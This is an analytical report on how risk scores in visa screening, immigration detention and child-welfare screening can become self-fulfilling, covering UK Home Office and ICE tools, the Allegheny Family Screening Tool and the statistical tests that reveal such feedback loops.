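Managers' own statements are better evidence that the ratings influenced decisions. In 2017 Bolt's inspectors disputed some of the decisions they sampled, and managers appeared to defend those decisions by citing the colour rating. Years later, another manager told inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue", according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), a report by Bolt's successor.

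That manager was exaggerating, since Croydon granted almost half of its red visitor applications. Among applications to settle in the UK, it granted a larger share of red ones (72%) than amber ones (63%). In 2019, Bolt watched an officer grant two linked red applications after checking the evidence, and he was confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically. He was less sure that they considered green ones individually. At the time, officers were granting 99.5% of green applications from African visitors, compared with 55% of red ones.

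The Home Office could have tested whether the colours influenced decisions by hiding them on some applications, chosen at random, and comparing the decisions with those on similar applications whose colours officers could see. Instead, it treated officers' decisions as an independent check on the ratings, although the officers had seen the ratings first. An internal review in 2018 found that officers had granted 65% of red applications from India, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". Internal guidance likewise said that officers should refuse very few green applications if staff were refining the tool properly.

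### How a nationality could stay on the list

UK law generally prohibits discrimination by nationality, but a minister can authorise immigration staff to examine people of some nationalities more closely. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2015) announced such an authorisation, based on statistics and intelligence. Officials would review the list of nationalities every quarter.

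According to UK Human Rights Blog, a nationality could join the list if its members had many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstaying and working without permission. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and the law, argued that this made the system circular, because a listed nationality got more red ratings, officers refused red applications more often, and the refusals helped to keep the nationality on the list. JCWI's legal policy director, Chai Patel, called the bias "self-amplifying" in an article quoted in EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*.

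Suppose the Home Office lists every nationality with a visa refusal rate above 5%, and officers check applications from listed nationalities more closely. Countries A and B each have 10,000 applicants, and 1,000 applications from each country contain a false document. Country A is already on the list, so officers check its applications closely and find 900 of the false documents. They check country B's quickly and find 300. A stays on the list with a refusal rate of 9%, and B stays off it with 3%. The same thing happens next quarter. As in the urn model of police patrols, collecting more data in the same way will not correct the mistake.

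This example shows the detection route, and every refusal in it is justified. The record route would add unjustified refusals. Visitors have to satisfy the officer that they will leave at the end of their trip, so an officer can refuse someone who has done nothing wrong but has too little proof. If a red rating makes the officer harder to satisfy, the resulting refusal counts as an adverse event, even though the only adverse thing that happened was the officer's decision.

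Overstaying, by contrast, happens after the officer has granted the visa. Closer checks on applications from country A do not cause its visitors to overstay, and may reduce overstaying by keeping out those most likely to do it. If the Home Office gave overstaying enough weight, country A could eventually leave the list. The strength of the feedback loop therefore depended on the weight given to each kind of adverse event, which the Home Office has not published.

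The strength of the loop also depended on how listing a nationality affected an applicant's rating. UK Human Rights Blog reports that applicants of a listed nationality automatically got a red rating. In its formal reply to Bolt's second report, the Home Office described the list as one of several criteria that the tool applied "in combination". If the Home Office is right, a strong application could still avoid a red rating, and the loop would have been weaker.

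A smaller feedback loop may have affected individuals. Bolt found that the Home Office's guidance on the tool included "previous refusals" among the standard "building blocks". This suggests that a refusal could worsen the same person's next rating, whatever their nationality.

### The case that never reached a hearing

In June 2020 JCWI and Foxglove asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). They argued that it discriminated by race and that its results were irrational because of the feedback loop. On 3 August government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, and it stopped on 7 August.

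Patel described this as the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system and said that the Home Office had effectively conceded the claim. The Home Office told the *Guardian* that it did not accept the allegations. The campaigners' barristers at Monckton Chambers (2020) reported that their clients got the result they wanted and a promise of equality and data protection assessments for the new system. But no judge ruled on whether the tool was unlawful or whether the loop existed.

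The public evidence shows that the tool used nationality and that officers refused red applications far more often than green ones. If UK Human Rights Blog has described the criteria correctly, these refusals could count towards a nationality's place on the list. The evidence does not show that any nationality stayed on the list because of them. If the Home Office has kept the old lists and the figures behind them, it could check by recalculating each list without the refusals and seeing which nationalities drop off.

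The Home Office has refused to publish the list or the data, arguing that people could use them to cheat the system and that publication would damage relations with other countries. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration accepted that it was right to be wary of cheating. Both objections to publishing the list are reasonable, but they would not prevent an inspector from doing the recalculation in private and reporting how many nationalities were affected.

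### The nationality list returns

The replacement at first ignored nationality. Staff checked whether applicants met four conditions:

- They had visited the UK or Ireland, or lived in one of a group of mostly EU countries, in the past five years.
- The trip would cost no more than a tenth of their annual income.
- They or the person paying had been in work for two years.
- They would stay for less than a month.

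Anyone who met at least three criteria was classed as "non-complex" and assigned to a junior officer, while everyone else was classed as "complex" and assigned to a more senior one.

In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, and a month later it partly automated the process under the name Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). Neal reports that the list now depended on how many people of a nationality had claimed asylum in the UK, or on how often officers had refused applicants of that nationality under two rules on false information and deception. A refusal for too little proof of income would therefore no longer count against other people from the same country.

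This narrows the record route but leaves the detection route open. In one week, the Croydon team that carries out extra checks found 80 to 100 forgeries in applications that CARS had sent it, notably more than staff used to find. These may all have been real forgeries, but if forgeries lead to refusals that count towards the list, the Home Office also needs a random audit sample that includes unlisted nationalities.

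Neal's inspectors examined 41 "risk profiles" that marked an application as complex, covering 21 nationalities. None relied on nationality alone. One very broad profile covered people of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain place. About 6% of them had claimed asylum after getting a visa. This is better evidence than a refusal rate, because the asylum claims came after the visa decision. However, the other 94% also had to go through the slower process. Of the applications received worldwide on 1 November 2022, the Home Office decided 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days but only 50% of the complex ones. Both groups paid the same standard fee.

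The inspectors found less evidence than Bolt had in 2017 that the rating influenced decisions. They found none in 81 of 100 files. In the other 19, the officer had written that they had taken the rating into account, which staff said was standard wording.

Staff at one centre also created a feedback loop. They noticed that junior officers often passed on non-complex applications from certain places as too difficult, so they began sending all applications from those places straight to senior officers, whatever CARS recommended. An applicant could therefore wait longer because officers had found earlier applications from the same place difficult, and no junior officer would have the chance to find out whether the new one was easy.

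CARS now has versions for other kinds of visa. The one for spouses and other family members does not use nationality, and the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (family migration)* (2025) states that this version is not machine learning. The student version allows routing by nationality, and some students face closer scrutiny as a result, according to the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution*.

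### Why applicants abroad seldom contest a rating

The streaming tool's ratings were internal, and applicants could not check whether their nationality was on the list. Most people who are refused a visitor visa have no right of appeal. They can ask a British court to review the decision, which may cost far more than the trip, or apply again. A new application cost £87 in 2017, and the earlier refusal could count against it.

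The evidence may also be missing. Bolt's inspectors asked Croydon for 160 files in 2017, and the centre could not find 21 of them. Many others lacked copies of the documents the officer had relied on, so even a manager could not have checked the decision properly.

The pressure on the Home Office came from groups in the UK, such as JCWI and a group of MPs with an interest in Africa. Foxglove said that universities and charities had stopped trying to invite colleagues from certain countries. These colleagues probably had strong applications, because they had a job to return to and a host to vouch for them. If they no longer apply, the refusal rate for their nationality may rise even though nobody's behaviour in the UK has changed.

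### Choosing people for enforcement

The Home Office uses another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), on people already in the UK. It recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year making freedom-of-information requests before it received any details. Asian Lite (2024) reports that the data include biometrics, ethnicity, criminal convictions and health markers. Eastern Eye (2024) reports that the tool has been in operation since 2019–20 and covers children as well as adults. At the time, the Home Office was using it in removal cases among about 41,000 asylum seekers.

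The Home Office told the information regulator, the ICO, that IPIC belongs to a "Business Rules programme". This suggests that officials wrote its rules, as in Robodebt, although news reports call IPIC artificial intelligence. The ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold parts of the documents to protect immigration controls. Computer Weekly reported that Privacy International has since complained to the ICO that IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring break privacy law.

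Critics mainly fear that caseworkers will approve IPIC's recommendations without thinking. Such approvals could also make the tool look accurate, because a high removal rate among the people it recommends would partly reflect how hard staff had worked on their cases. There is no public evidence that the Home Office uses removal rates to assess IPIC.

### The American detention software

*Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018) reports that a 2009 study for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) recommended a risk assessment that would reserve detention for people who posed a serious danger. The government adopted the Risk Classification Assessment in 2012. An officer answers questions about a person, and the software assesses how likely they are to abscond or endanger the public. It then makes a recommendation, which ICE staff can accept or override.

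The risk assessment was supposed to reduce detention, but ICE still detained 80% of the people it arrested in the 2013 financial year. The American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can’t Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* blames laws that require ICE to detain many people regardless of their risk. Some of these detentions therefore can't be used to judge the software or the officers.

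ICE staff overrode nearly 22% of the software's recommendations in the first year and 7.6% after ICE changed the software in 2014, according to Vice. The rate may have fallen because the recommendations matched staff decisions more closely, rather than because they were more accurate. While the software still recommended releasing people, officers rejected those recommendations more than half the time but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. ICE could therefore reduce overrides by making the software recommend detention more often, without learning anything new about who was dangerous.

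The software stopped recommending release on bond, a payment that people lose if they abscond. In 2017 ICE removed the option to recommend release at all, so the software eventually recommended detention for everyone. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first to obtain and publish the scoring method, in *Manipulating Risk*. In a later study of government data, Koulish and Evans (2022) describe the assessment's history as one of "manipulation, subversion, and bias".

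In 2017, the number of people with no criminal history detained by ICE tripled to more than 43,000. The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, a lawsuit to obtain records about the software, presents this as an immediate effect of the change. But the new Trump administration had also told ICE to arrest a much wider range of people, so the software cannot explain the whole increase.

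Once the software recommended detention for everyone, it was no longer predicting who would abscond. The Intercept (2020) reported another lawsuit, which alleged that ICE's New York office was using the software to rubber-stamp detentions when the law required a decision about each individual. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against the office's practice later that year.

Even the original version would have been hard to check because of selective labels. People in detention cannot abscond, so ICE never learns which of them it could safely have released.

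### Does detention make people lose their cases?

Detention could still contribute to a different outcome, a deportation order, which officials might later take as proof that ICE was right to hold the person. The most obvious way is by making it harder to get a lawyer. US immigration courts generally do not provide one, and finding and paying for one from a detention centre is hard. In *A National Study of Access to Counsel in Immigration Court* (2015), Eagly and Shafer found that 14% of detained immigrants had a lawyer, compared with about two thirds of those never detained, and that people with lawyers won far more often.

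This doesn't prove that detention causes people to lose. ICE has to detain many people with criminal convictions, who often have weaker cases, and lawyers may prefer clients who are likely to win. Better evidence comes from American criminal courts, where Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) compared defendants assigned roughly at random to stricter or more lenient bail judges. Those detained because they had a strict judge were more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty.

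Immigration courts have no guilty pleas, but a detained person can accept deportation to get out of detention, so a similar effect seems likely. Researchers would need people with similar scores and legal claims whom different officers had treated differently to measure this effect for the Risk Classification Assessment. The officers' overrides might provide such cases from the early years, but hardly any from after 2017.

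### Living people in the death records

In April 2025 American news organisations reported that the Social Security Administration, which runs the US public pension system, had listed more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead. The government wanted to push them to leave the country. Banks, employers and other agencies rely on Social Security records, so people listed as dead can lose their jobs, benefits and access to their money.

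The officials made these entries deliberately, without using a model or prediction, and knew that the people were alive. The entries could not literally come true, but other organisations' systems would treat the people as dead because their records depended on the false entries. Correcting such an entry usually means visiting a Social Security office with proof of identity, which is frightening for someone the government is trying to deport.

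## Predicting foster care placement in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has published most details of the score it uses to screen reports of child neglect and abuse, whereas the Home Office and ICE kept their scoring methods secret. The score's designers also tested whether it predicts danger to children or only the authorities' reactions to their families.

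The county must investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, but staff can dismiss reports of less specific risks (Allegheny County Department of Human Services [DHS], 2024). The latter made up three quarters of the 15,768 reports in 2017. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped call screeners and their supervisors decide which of these to investigate.

### From a phone call to a score

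Suppose Dana is a single mother, and a teacher reports that her two children often come to school hungry. The call screener enters the family's details, and software searches the county's records of child welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation, births and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. The software gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the higher of the two. A score of 20 puts a child in the highest-risk 5%.

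*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool's second version, which replaced the first in late 2018. The second version uses LASSO, a machine-learning method that weights each fact and drops those that add little to the prediction. It kept 126 of 451 possible facts after training on 32,224 records of reported children whom the county had investigated.

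The county investigates by default if a household scores above 17 and includes a child aged 16 or younger, which is true of about 24% of reports. A supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons. Another 4% of reports have low scores and involve only children aged 12 or older, and the county dismisses these by default. For all other reports, the screener sees the score without a recommendation.

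The score predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. In the designers' test data, about 55% of the children who scored 20 went into care within that period. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The designers dropped that prediction, partly because repeated calls can come from a custody dispute, and partly because racial disproportion was greatest at the reporting stage.

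### A target the county helps to decide

Authorities decide whether to remove a child, and their decision may not reflect real danger. If every removal counts as proof of danger, a high score can come true by the record route. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) also points out that the decision to investigate can change the likelihood of removal, so a high score that brings an investigator to Dana's home could come true by the detection route as well.

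In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), Allegheny County DHS addressed the question "Doesn't the AFST just predict child welfare system decision-making?" It answered that a judge decides on removals and that parents, children and the county all have lawyers, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. This is only partly convincing, because a judge cannot rule on a family that the county never brings to court. Vaithianathan and colleagues were more forthcoming and accepted as valid the concern that such a model may predict "system response" instead of the underlying risk.

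The model's inputs include earlier reports about the family, earlier case openings and earlier stays in foster care. The county keeps a report for a year and 120 days even if investigators find nothing, and for more than five years if they confirm it. The county also has a record of drug treatment that a mother received at public expense, but not of treatment that a wealthier mother paid for at a private clinic.

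Contact with services does not always raise a score. The county found that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families. But it acknowledges that the model rates many older children as high-risk because of their long history with child protection and other services. A high score could therefore lead the county to investigate Dana and open a case, and that case could raise her children's scores the next time the teacher calls, even if nothing at home has changed.

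The county limited this loop by hiding the scores from investigators and courts. The score can lead to an investigation of Dana, but it cannot directly influence what the investigator or a judge thinks of her. The training data for the second version also ended in July 2016, just before the tool went into use, so the tool's scores cannot have affected that data. They could have affected the data for a model trained on later cases.

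### Injuries, suicide attempts and cancer

Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the scores with visits to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. The county does not control whether a child breaks an arm, so a link between scores and injuries would be evidence that the model detects real danger. The data covered 82,211 records of reported children from 2010 to 2014.

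The table compares the odds of a later hospital visit for children in high-risk reports with the odds for other reported children. A figure of 1 means the odds were the same, and 1.73 means they were 73% higher for children in high-risk reports.

| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
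| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Cancer served as a placebo test. Neglect doesn't cause childhood cancer, so a link between cancer and high scores would suggest that high-scoring children differ in some other way, such as how often they use this hospital. Vaithianathan and colleagues concluded that there was no strong link. That conclusion is fair for all children together, for whom the plausible range for the odds ratio is 0.95 to 1.61. But the placebo test failed for non-Black children. Their range is 1.16 to 2.43, and the estimate is slightly higher than the one for injuries from abuse. Childhood cancer is rare, so this result may be due to chance.

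The scores also predicted deaths and near-deaths that met the legal criteria for a review and happened more than 50 days after the report. Each additional point was associated with about 0.07 more of these cases per 1,000 children. If the increase is the same for every point, the rate is about 1.4 per 1,000 higher at the highest score than at the lowest.

The model predicts removals better than it predicts injuries. Children in high-risk reports were about three times as likely as others to enter foster care, while their odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 73% higher. Some of this gap may come from the authorities reacting to a family's history. However, a hungry or unsupervised child may never need a hospital, so we should expect a weaker link with injuries even if every removal was justified.

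### What call screeners do with the score

Under the first version, call screeners and supervisors often did not follow the score.

| Score category | Reports investigated | Cases opened, as a share of those investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" investigation | 61% | 45% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| Low | 31% | 35% |

Investigators opened more cases for families with high scores, although they could not see the scores. This suggests that the scores reflect something investigators also find worrying, but the investigators may have known the same family history.

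The county wanted its staff to follow the scores more closely. Its researchers had found that, before the tool was introduced, staff dismissed one in four children whom the model would have put in its highest risk category and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, only 1% of which led to removal. Screeners had reasons for doubting the scores. They relied more on a family's circumstances than on the risk of removal, according to a study of the tool by Kawakami and colleagues summarised in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023). They also knew little about how the tool worked and made a game of guessing its behaviour, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

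*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or low ones, but seldom changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. If Allegheny's screeners behave similarly, any feedback loop will be weak for most families and strongest for those with the highest scores.

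*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported afterwards. The county did not investigate a larger share of children, but more of those it investigated had a case opened or, if not, were reported again within 60 days. The county counts this as better identification of children in need. However, the measure depends on the agency's own decisions, and the study had no randomised comparison group. The county also changed its rules on visiting young children during the study.

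### Scores that investigators can see

Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (2024) examines tools that staff use later, when they decide whether to confirm that maltreatment took place. It covers about a million investigations in 121 counties in eight states, not including Pennsylvania. Almost all of these counties used software that flags a child for extra review if the estimated chance of another confirmed case within 12 months is above 50%. The agency that sees the flag also records the outcome, so these tools have less protection against self-fulfilment than Allegheny's.

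Eiermann matched investigations from the year after each county adopted its tool with similar ones from the year before. The confirmation rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 4% of the usual rate. It fell by 1.2 points for Hispanic children and 0.8 for Black children, with no clear change for white children. But the decline for Black children disappeared when Eiermann used only the third to tenth months after adoption and the same months a year earlier.

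Among the tenth of children at highest risk, confirmations rose by 2.1 points. These children were more than twice as likely as those in the lowest-risk tenth to come from families on public assistance. The scores could have caused this rise by being self-fulfilling, or by helping staff find maltreatment they had been missing. Eiermann could not tell which had happened. Because the software companies do not release their scores, Eiermann had to estimate the children's risk independently.

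Children were also 1.3 percentage points more likely to have another confirmed case within a year. The tools probably did not cause this increase, though self-fulfilling predictions could produce one like it. Eiermann found the same increase in a placebo test that set each county's adoption date a year too early.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence on a tool like Allegheny's comes from a randomized trial in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar score from the same group of designers, which also predicts a child's removal from home within two years. From November 2020 to March 2022, software randomly selected the families whose scores the screening teams could see. Families reported again stayed in the same group. The trial included 4,681 children.

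Grimon and Mills tracked the children in statewide hospital records, leaving out the first 30 days because an investigation can itself lead to medical visits. They combined six kinds of visit that are more common among maltreated children into an index of harm. They had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Visits for injuries fell by 21%, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child, though this result was slightly less certain.

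The teams achieved this without following the scores. They investigated no more children than before, and the share they investigated was nearly the same at every level of risk, with or without the tool. When they had it, their notes more often mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams some searching through old records, so they could concentrate on the new report. In their simulations, teams with the score did better than a rule that followed it automatically.

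The trial also directly tests self-fulfilment, because it compares outcomes for children whose scores staff saw with outcomes for children whose scores they did not see. Teams did not investigate more high-scoring children when they saw the scores, so the scores had little chance to come true through increased detection. Grimon and Mills found no effect on removals either, but only about 2% of the children went into care. The trial had roughly a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change, so it could have missed a substantial effect.

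Teams without the tool investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, while teams using it investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial included only 170 Black children, too few for a reliable estimate. Gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income in harm recorded by hospitals also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, but Grimon and Mills withdrew that result after tracing it to a problem with a software command. Their study belongs to a research programme led by two of the tool's designers, who have an interest in its success, so an independent replication would be valuable. COVID-19 disrupted a trial at another agency, leaving it too small to measure effects on children.

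### Disability, poverty and race

The American Civil Liberties Union analysed Allegheny's data and found that the tool gave higher scores to households with disabled residents and led to more investigations of Black families, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents.

Disability can affect the score through health records. The second version uses data on whether members of the household have used mental health or drug services and how recently. The county replies that using a service does not in itself raise a score, because the effect depends on who used it, what it was and how long ago. That does not answer the objection that people who seek public treatment give the county more information to score them on. The designers dropped most of the health data from the second version only because the diagnosis categories had changed, and they planned to restore some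 of it.

They dropped records of welfare benefits for a similar reason. The model still uses the poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. A poor family can therefore have a different score from a rich one before anyone reports either family.

The model does not use race as an input, but many of its inputs are related to race. By the end of 2017, 47% of Black children had scored 15 or more, compared with 39% of white children. The designers found that high-scoring Black children were slightly more likely to go into care than non-Black children with similar scores, so the model did not exaggerate Black children's risk of removal. This is reassuring only if the authorities remove Black and white children at the same level of danger. In the hospital data, a high-risk report raised the odds of injury less for Black children.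 Their scores may reflect past surveillance more and danger less, but the figures would look the same if lower-scoring Black children also had many injuries.

The county's best defence of the tool is that the old system was worse. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the racial gap in case openings narrowed after the tool arrived, mainly because the county opened more cases for white children. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, in a study that *Rethinking "Risk"* also summarises, found that the tool's recommendations alone would have produced larger racial gaps than the screeners' actual decisions. These findings can both be right. The tool may have improved on past practice because staff felt free to ignore it.

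### The tool in 2026

At the end of October 2026, the county's website still described the tool as in use. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. A document that DHS published in May 2024 was more accurate, describing safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. The newer wording presents a prediction of a court order as a prediction of harm.

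In 2019 the county was considering whether to show the score to supervisors of investigations, and acknowledged the risk of "reinforcing our own system behavior". Showing them the score would remove one of the main safeguards against it becoming self-fulfilling. Eiermann found that since late 2018 more places had abandoned tools for use during investigations than had adopted them. Those that abandoned them usually did so because the long-term benefits were small.

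### How a score can be both right and self-fulfilling

Suppose 200 of 1,000 high-scoring children and 50 of 1,000 low-scoring children are in serious danger. Without knowing which ones, the county investigates 60% of the high-scoring children and 30% of the low-scoring children, close to the real rates. Courts then remove every endangered child whom investigators find, 120 from the high-scoring group and 15 from the low-scoring group. High-scoring children are therefore eight times as likely to go into care, although they are only four times as likely to be in danger.

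The score in this example detects real danger, but the investigations it prompts make it look twice as good as it is. Training the model only on investigated children, as Allegheny did, corrects this overestimate but not the effect of Dana's growing file.

The hospital records are reasonable evidence that Allegheny's score tracks real danger, though the failed cancer test makes the size of the link uncertain. The published inputs show how an investigation prompted by the score could raise a family's next score, but nobody has measured how much an unnecessary investigation raises it. The county could measure this by recalculating scores for families reported more than once, leaving out the entries that the earlier investigation created. If the recalculated scores predicted hospital injuries just as well, those entries would reflect the county's own past decisions without adding information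 about the child.

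## Tests that reveal a self-fulfilling classification

Allegheny County could compare its scores with hospital records, but most agencies judge a score by how often its predictions come true. That method fails when the score helps produce the outcome. Other tests can reveal the problem, although most work for only one or two of the three routes.

### When harm improves the accuracy figure

Analysts often measure a model by its AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person who had the predicted outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

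In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model's AUC can rise because the model is harming people. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict who will live another six months and treats only those likely to. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. The hospital now treats the wrong patients, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

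Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind.

| Hospital policy | Survivors with slow tumours | Survivors with fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, and the AUC rises because those deaths widen the gap between the two groups. If the hospital had treated nobody before, a rise in AUC would instead mean that the newly treated patients were living longer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each case.

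| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| People with good prospects | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| People at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| People at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

These readings assume that there are only two kinds of patient, the old policy was the same for everyone and the mix of patients doesn't change. The last row resembles a benefits agency that starts freezing the payments of high-risk claimants. If the model's AUC rises, the freezes may be causing incorrect claims. But incorrect claims are harder to establish than deaths in a hospital, and the AUC would also rise if officers searched flagged files harder or the software closed more of them by default.

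Analysts also check whether a model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 40% of people with a score of 40% have the outcome. The cancer model would fail this check because it predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% survive. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect.

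A failed calibration check is therefore a useful warning, but it can have other causes. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes caused by the model from outside changes, such as an ageing population. The usual response to either is to retrain the model, which here would lower the prediction for fast tumours to 20% and remove the warning.

### Predictions that never changed

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, produced a similar rise in accuracy in an online game. Players could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The prediction was already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Even so, 41% of players in the first study took only the second box, compared with 26% when they were told that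 a random wheel had filled it.

In a later study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the result after each one. The "AI" gave fake predictions, always "both boxes" for some players and "only the second" for the others. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds. Players in the first group kept finding the second box empty, and more of them began to take both. By the last round, about 69% of them took both boxes, as predicted. Choices in the other group hardly changed.

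The system's accuracy rose because the players were learning, perhaps simply to take the sure dollar after finding an empty box. An analyst who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the system was learning. The stakes were small and most benefit claimants never see their scores, so the game is little guide to how often this happens at an agency, but it shows that a fixed and arbitrary prediction can become more accurate if it decides what people get.

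### Where retraining ends up

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its mathematical form. Let θ stand for a model's settings, Z for a case with its details and outcome, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on that case. In ordinary machine learning, the cases come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that arises when people use the model with settings θ. The average error, called the performative risk, is

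PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all. A stable model, θₛ, has the lowest error on the data that it produces itself:

θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ).

Retraining such a model on new data gives the same model again.

Suppose an employment office gives its best courses to people with low risk scores, as in Zezulka and Genin's example. It scores two equally large groups, A and B, for their risk of being unemployed in a year. If everyone had a score of 50%, the unemployment rate would be 60% in A and 40% in B. Every 10 points above 50 in a group's score adds 3 points to its unemployment rate, because its members get worse courses, and every 10 points below 50 subtracts 3 points. The office retrains its scoring model every year.

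| Year | Score for A | Unemployed in A | Score for B | Unemployed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 63% | 40% | 37% |
| 3 | 63% | 63.9% | 37% | 36.1% |
| Eventually | 64.3% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

The final scores are perfectly calibrated, and more retraining will not change them. But about 4 in every 100 people in group A are out of work because of the scores.

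This is a version of a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues. Let μ be how far each group's unemployment rate would be from 50% without any influence from the scores (here 0.1), and ε the strength of that influence (0.3). The stable score then lies μ/(1 − ε) from 50%. The optimal score, which minimises the office's average squared error without regard to the jobseekers' interests, lies μ/(1 − 2ε) from 50%. This gives optimal scores of 75% for A and 25% for B. Using them would raise unemployment in A to 67.5%, still below the predicted 75%. Yet their average squared error is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable scores, because outcomes are easier to predict when the two groups are further apart. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), distinguishes learning, or fitting the current data better, from steering, or pushing the data towards something easier to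 predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that a stable model can be far from optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in general neither property implies the other.

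A stable model can also be unfair. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two small examples. In the first, people leave a service if its predictions fit them badly. The model fits the majority best, so the minority shrinks from 30% of users to 26% in the first round and eventually disappears. In the second, one group of applicants can inflate its test scores and the other hardly can. Retraining raises the pass mark until it offsets the inflation. The model's decisions are then correct for everyone in the first group but for only 88% of the second, because it rejects some qualified people in that group. Jin and colleagues also found that common fairness corrections can prevent retraining from reaching a stable model.

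A prediction that partly defeats itself can still settle at an undesirable value. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk of illness is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors give more treatment for higher scores, the score may settle at 30%. The patient then gets a milder treatment than they need, and their risk stays at 30%, matching the score.

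Retraining can also correct mistakes. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that, in a linear model, retraining tends towards factors that do not depend on the model, even if the model's own influence is stronger. At the employment office, retraining exaggerated a real difference between A and B. If the groups had been alike, it would have shrunk any false difference in their scores to zero. In the urn model of police patrols, by contrast, early chance differences persist.

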